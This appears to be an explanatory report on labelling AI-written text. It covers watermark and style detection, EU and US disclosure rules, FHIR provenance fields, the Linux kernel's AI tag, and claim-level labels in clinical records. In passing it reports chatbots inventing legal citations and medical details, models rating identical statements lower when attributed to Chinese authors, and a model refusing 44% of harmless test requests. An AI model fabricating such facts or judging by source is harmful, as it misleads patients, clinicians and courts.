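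Desyatirikov's work shows how hard it is to check for a watermark without the key. He asked Claude Fable 5.1 to write particular numbers and then choose one of four fruits, to see whether the numbers shifted its choices as a keyed watermark would. He found nothing in his first ten configurations. With a redesigned test, he found a large shift in Fable and almost none in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. An open model without a watermark produced a shift of the same size.

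After Anthropic added watermarks to the two comparison models, one of them developed the same pattern as Fable, with no refusals. This makes a watermark the more likely explanation. Still, the test required thousands of responses to study one model, and it could only address whether the model marks its text, not whether a particular page came from it.

### Guessing from style

A clinic or court without the watermark key might use commercial software that checks whether a text reads like AI writing. Anthropic explains that such detectors look for habits such as the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]". People share these habits to some extent and also pick them up from reading AI text. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that a person is much more likely to accidentally write like Claude than to reproduce a watermark.

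These detectors may nonetheless produce fewer false positives than their reputation suggests. *A flag is not a verdict* describes a test of four tools, three of which produced no false positives. The SynthID setup in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* did worse, flagging 5.4% of unmarked texts. But a tool that wrongly flags none of 100 human texts could still have an actual false-positive rate of almost 3%.

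The bigger weakness of AI-text detectors is that they miss reworked text. After researchers put AI text through a program that makes it sound more human, one tool's detection rate fell to 22.5% and another's to 2.5%. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pages that patients bring to a doctor are reworked chatbot text, and a detector finds 22.5% of them with no false positives. It flags about 68 pages, but about 232 of the 932 it passes are also chatbot text. A clean result therefore lowers the doctor's estimate of the chance that a page came from a chatbot only from 30% to 25%. With the weaker tool, the estimate would hardly change.

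A style detector also gives a court less to examine. With a watermark, an expert who has the key can recount the green tokens and explain how likely that count is to occur by chance. A style score depends on which texts the company used to build its detector and how closely those texts resemble the document. Hospital notes and legal briefs are full of stock phrases no matter who writes them, so a detector that works well on student essays may do worse on them.

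### What a mark leaves unknown

Anthropic states that its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release a person wrote could be marked because Claude cleaned it up. If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation, it may choose too few words for a detector to find the watermark. Li makes a related point about textGrain, whose result doesn't show how much of a passage came from a person rather than AI.

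A detector also cannot tell true sentences from false ones. On the patient's page, the model wrote her correct date of birth and the false allergy by the same process. Comparing every line with her own records before printing the page would not have changed its z. In the *Lacey* case, the associate might have learned from a watermark that a chatbot had written part of the outline, but he would still have had to look up every case to find the invented ones.

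A missing mark is equally hard to interpret, because the text may come from a person, an unmarked model, or a marked model whose words someone has changed. If a clinic treated unmarked pages as the patient's own account, it would give the most credit to chatbot text that patients had reworded, and patients are least likely to remember where that text came from.

Signed records can give errors undue authority, because readers may take "valid signature" to mean "verified content". A valid signature on the patient's page would prove that a particular company's software issued the record and that nobody has changed the page since, but the allergy listed there would still be false. C2PA's assertions could in principle include a statement that a doctor had reviewed the page, but the signature would confirm only who issued that statement.

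## Disclosure rules and origin labels in courts, health records and code

Whether a chatbot's text is marked as AI-generated depends partly on whether someone is required to mark it. The EU places this duty mainly on AI companies, while American courts place it on the person who signs a filing. Health records have fields for a text's origin, but clinics can leave them empty. Linux developers tried a tag for AI-assisted code and dropped it within months.

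### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a format that software can read. It exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. A chatbot that corrects a patient's spelling probably falls under this exemption, but one that turns her story into a clinical summary does not.

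The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The extension came from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council of the EU adopted on June 29, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*. Content that entered circulation before August 2 needs no mark, although the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. An AI-generated page that a patient saved in July can therefore stay in her chart unmarked.

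Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people and organizations that use AI under their own authority, to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a patient who hands a chatbot's page to her doctor has no duty to label it. A lawyer who uses AI at work is a deployer, but she files a brief to persuade a judge, not to inform the public. Article 50 also doesn't require either of them to preserve a mark that the provider added.

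Deployers don't have to label public-interest text after human review or editorial control if someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’* (2026) describes the duty as covering content that nobody has reviewed. The exemption makes sense for a newspaper whose editors check facts. But the doctor who signed "Continue tacrolimus" had also reviewed the text, at least formally, and a hospital could drop the label from an online health guide after an equally quick look.

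The European Commission published a code of practice on June 10, 2026, with practical steps for meeting these duties. The code is voluntary (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for companies that need to show they comply (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

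### What American courts ask of the person who signs

Some American courts require filers to disclose any use of AI, and others only require them to vouch for what they file. *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, requires anyone who prepares a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page. Anyone who files a brief without the disclosure certifies that no part of it came from AI.

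In *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2025), a federal judge in Colorado, requires every filing to include a certificate stating whether AI was used, with the signatures of everyone who helped draft the filing. If they used AI, they must certify that a person reviewed the language it drafted, even if someone later edited that language.

New York's courts chose the opposite approach. According to the New York State Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), filers should not have to disclose AI use because they already have a duty to be accurate, with or without AI. Florida has banned local disclosure rules. The Florida Supreme Court's *Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) replaced differing local orders with one statewide promise about citations.

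| Court | In force since | Disclosure of AI use | What the signer vouches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas | September 2024 | Required in briefs | No AI use, if the brief has no disclosure |
| Judge Wang, Colorado | December 2025 | Required in every filing | Human review of AI-drafted language, and real authorities |
| New York state courts | June 2026 | Not required statewide, but judges may add their own rules | Under the model rule, no fabricated material |
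| Florida state courts | June 2026 | Local courts may not require it | Authorities that exist and are accurately cited |

All four apply to people without lawyers, but not to every document they file. In 2024 a federal judge held that the Texas rule covers only briefs, so a man representing himself could not have broken it with his complaint, according to Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024). New York's policy does not cover evidence. If a patient suing her clinic submitted a chatbot's summary of her medical history as an exhibit, the policy would not apply to it.

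The *Lacey* brief shows how much a disclosure rule's wording matters when text passes through several people. Under the Texas rule, the K&L Gates associate would have left out the disclosure in good faith and certified something false, because Copeland had not told him about the AI. If writing an outline counts as drafting, Wang's rule would also have required a signature from Copeland, the one person who could have disclosed the AI use.

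Judges enforce disclosure rules separately from accuracy. In *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), the court found that a lawyer had left the required disclosure of generative AI use out of a response he filed. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) reports that the judge sanctioned him under the local rule and Rule 11, but not for fake citations.

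Courts are still adopting both disclosure rules and verification rules. In October 2026, the superior court of Cherokee County, near Atlanta, began requiring AI disclaimers after someone used AI to draft motions in a murder case (WSB-TV, *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court*, 2026). In November, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, posted a rule that takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human verified every cited authority and quotation (Henderson, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, 2026). If they don't comply, the court may treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document or dismiss the appeal.

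The Tenth Circuit could already punish such errors. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), it upheld a ruling against a woman representing herself and cited her misuse of AI as an alternative ground for dismissing her appeal. The new certificate mainly adds a reminder before filing. Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers argued that existing rules were enough, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026).

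### Fields for origin in health records

Many health record systems exchange data in a format called FHIR, maintained by the standards organization HL7. FHIR splits a record into small units called resources, such as one allergy or one prescription. Its *Provenance* resource describes where another resource came from. It lists that resource, the time, the people or systems involved and any source document. Each person or system has a role, such as author, informant (who supplied the information) or verifier.

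These fields could describe the penicillin line fairly well. The patient would be the informant, the chatbot the author and the scanned page the source, and nobody would be listed as verifier. FHIR's allergy resource also has a status field, with values such as "unconfirmed", "confirmed" and "refuted". HL7 has labels for information that a patient asserted, and its project *AI Transparency on FHIR* extends this approach to data that an AI produced.

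FHIR has a field for the author, but that doesn't mean a clinic fills it in. The standard doesn't require the patient to disclose the author either. If the front desk doesn't know that a chatbot wrote the page, the system may record only the employee who scanned it, which would be accurate but leave out the chatbot. Software can also miss a complete Provenance resource, because it is separate from the entry it describes and a program that requests only the allergies may not receive it.

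### The Linux kernel's tag for AI-assisted code

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Volunteers and paid developers email changes, called patches, to maintainers, who decide what to include. Early in 2026, the project asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version if they had used AI.

The developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening this to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming models gave companies free advertising and added little information. Corbet (2026) circulated the change in July in *coding-assistants* and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before applying patches. The project adopted the shorter form in a later version of *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation.

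Others wanted no tag. Layton (2026), in *Documentation*, argued that contributors didn't follow the rule consistently and that nobody had a clear purpose for the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in the same thread that the tag was already useful for many patches he handled.

*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the developers decided in October to drop the AI tag requirement. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. In its account of the meeting, LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) describes a suggestion to put this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The maintainer would then learn about the AI when deciding whether to accept the code. But a cover letter does not normally become part of the code's permanent history, so a developer or model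 reading that history years later would not see it. LPAR objects that nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI introduced a defect. That is a loss for research, though the tags would have given an unreliable answer because some contributors omitted them and a maintainer deleted some.

The current version of the Linux kernel documentation has no "Assisted-by" line. Only a human may sign off a patch, and that person must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. These rules apply equally to volunteers and employees.

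The policy also requires a more specific label, in which an assistant that finds and fixes a bug must report anything it could not do, such as build or test the fix. In the earlier login page example, the reviewer could find the likely mistake more easily from "I did not test whether another check covers this input" than from "AI-assisted", which describes so much code that she would learn little from it.

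### How a named source changes a model's judgment

A label can change how a model judges a text without helping it find errors. *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025, *Science Advances*) tested this on 4,800 short statements about 24 social, political and public health topics. Four models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, each wrote 50 statements per topic. All four then rated how far they agreed with every statement, ten times each, for 192,000 ratings in total. The researchers gave no author in some requests, and in others attributed the same text to another AI model or to a person of a particular nationality.

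Four models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time when no author was named, according to the University of Zurich. Attributing a statement to a person from China lowered the ratings from all four, including the model made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company. On Taiwan's sovereignty, the DeepSeek model's agreement fell by as much as 75%. Most of the models also agreed slightly less with text attributed to another AI.

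The words stayed the same, so the attribution caused the change. This makes the study better evidence about labels than the comparison of discharge notes with forum posts, where the claims differed too. But most of the statements were arguments on contested topics, which have no correct rating, so the study can't show whether an AI label makes a model better at rejecting false claims or just less willing to agree. Current models may also react differently from the 2025 ones.

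That difference is crucial for a clinic. In the hospital record study, AI wording alone did no measurable harm, so a model that discounted everything on a labeled page would penalize accurate text along with errors. Like the tests of format, a test of labels would need to include both true and false claims.

### The case for disclosure and the objections

The best argument for disclosure is that the person who passes on AI output often knows where it came from, and nobody later in the chain can recover that information. Copeland could have mentioned Gemini in the email in a few seconds, and the associate would then have had a reason to check the outline's cases before building a brief on them.

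One objection to disclosure rules is that people can't disclose what they don't know. In *AI and the Courts* (2026), Lebovits, a New York judge, points out that lawyers may use AI without knowing it because companies build it into ordinary software. He also asks whether a duty to disclose AI would extend to Grammarly or a spell-checker. Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation* reports that the committee behind New York's policy called a disclosure mandate impractical and counterproductive. Several New York judges require disclosure anyway. One, Aaron Maslow, asks lawyers to name the tool and the affected passages, which helps a reader more than a yes-or-no statement about the whole document.

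Disclosure may also penalize honest people. Suppose lawyers use AI for 50 of 100 briefs but disclose it in only 20, and a judge checks those 20 more closely. The other 30 AI-assisted briefs get less scrutiny, though they make up more than a third of the 80 unlabeled briefs. If all the AI-assisted briefs are equally likely to contain a fake case, 60% of those that do will be among those 30. The share could be higher, because lawyers who disclose may also be more careful.

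AI labels could do the most harm to people who benefit from using AI. Lebovits cites a Canadian study in which judges found that people without lawyers now submit clearer and better organized filings, though their arguments have not improved much. If judges discount everything with an AI label, those people have a reason to hide their use of a chatbot or give up a useful tool. A patient who fears that her doctor will dismiss a page from a chatbot has the same reason to hide where it came from.

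A label that appears on nearly everything also no longer helps readers decide what to check. The US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia (2025) has a standing order that gives filers a fixed sentence to sign, under penalty of perjury, stating that they reviewed the document independently. The threat of perjury may make some people check again. But lawyers can paste the sentence into every filing, and a judge who sees it in most briefs will have little reason to read any one of them more closely.

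Promises about accuracy, like Florida's, avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on identifying AI. They also cover a fake case that a person copied from an old brief. But the lawyers in *Lacey* and *Flycatcher* already had a duty to check their citations and didn't. Henderson reports that Charlotin has seen fewer cases of hallucinated citations worldwide in 2026, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. His database grew steadily through early October, so any decline up to then was small. A decline also wouldn't show which kind of rule works better, because the count doesn't separate courts that require disclosure from those that don't.

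A reasonable compromise is to require people who use AI to disclose it to the next person who relies on the text, and to attach the disclosure to particular claims where errors could do serious harm. Whoever signs the final text should vouch for the facts in any case.

### One dose, labeled as a separate claim

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she takes lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, but doesn't mention the dose. The chatbot's summary for her doctor lists "Lisinopril 20 mg daily". She gives the summary to the clinic and says it came from a chatbot. Her pharmacy has been dispensing 10 mg tablets, with instructions to take one a day.

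A clinic that labels each claim could handle the dose as follows.

| Step | What the record stores | What a later model reads |
|---|---|---|
| The page arrives | The page, with its origin | "Patient-supplied, AI-written, unchecked" above the text |
| Software extracts the dose | A separate claim with a link to the page; the medication list doesn't change | "Lisinopril 20 mg daily: patient-supplied, AI-written, unchecked. Not on medication list." |
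| A pharmacist compares it with the pharmacy record | Both doses and the date of the comparison | "Conflict: page lists 20 mg daily; pharmacy dispensed 10 mg daily. Ask patient." |
| The patient confirms that she takes one 10 mg tablet a day | The 20 mg claim as refuted; 10 mg on the medication list | "Lisinopril 10 mg daily: pharmacy record and patient agree. Earlier 20 mg claim refuted." |

The pharmacist still has to ask, because a pharmacy record shows what the woman received, not what she takes. Her doctor might have told her last week to take two tablets. If the doses had matched, the accurate status would have been "matches pharmacy record", which gives a later reader the reason to trust the claim.

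The doctor still needs to see the drug listed before anyone has checked the dose, so the clinic's AI should put it under a separate heading such as "Reported, not confirmed". Unlike the one-line caution in the fabricated-detail tests, this label doesn't depend on the model finding the claim suspicious. Because 20 mg is an ordinary dose, the model may not suspect an error.

The refuted claim has to stay in the record as long as the scanned page does, so that a later model that reads the page also reads the correction. The label must also be in the text the model receives. If it exists only in a database field and the software passes on only the words "Lisinopril 20 mg daily", the model reads them as an ordinary dose.

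Checking every claim this way would take too long. If the page has 40 claims, six of them about drugs or allergies, a pharmacist who spends two minutes per claim could check those six in 12 minutes, compared with 80 for the whole page. Software could compare the drugs first and leave only conflicts and missing records for the pharmacist. Many harmless claims would stay unchecked indefinitely, which is acceptable as long as they keep their labels.

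Pharmacy records cannot confirm some important claims. The woman with high B12 bought her supplement without a prescription, so a system that accepts only pharmacy data would always list it as unconfirmed. The clinic could ask her to bring the bottle and then record the supplement as "Patient takes daily; label seen by nurse".
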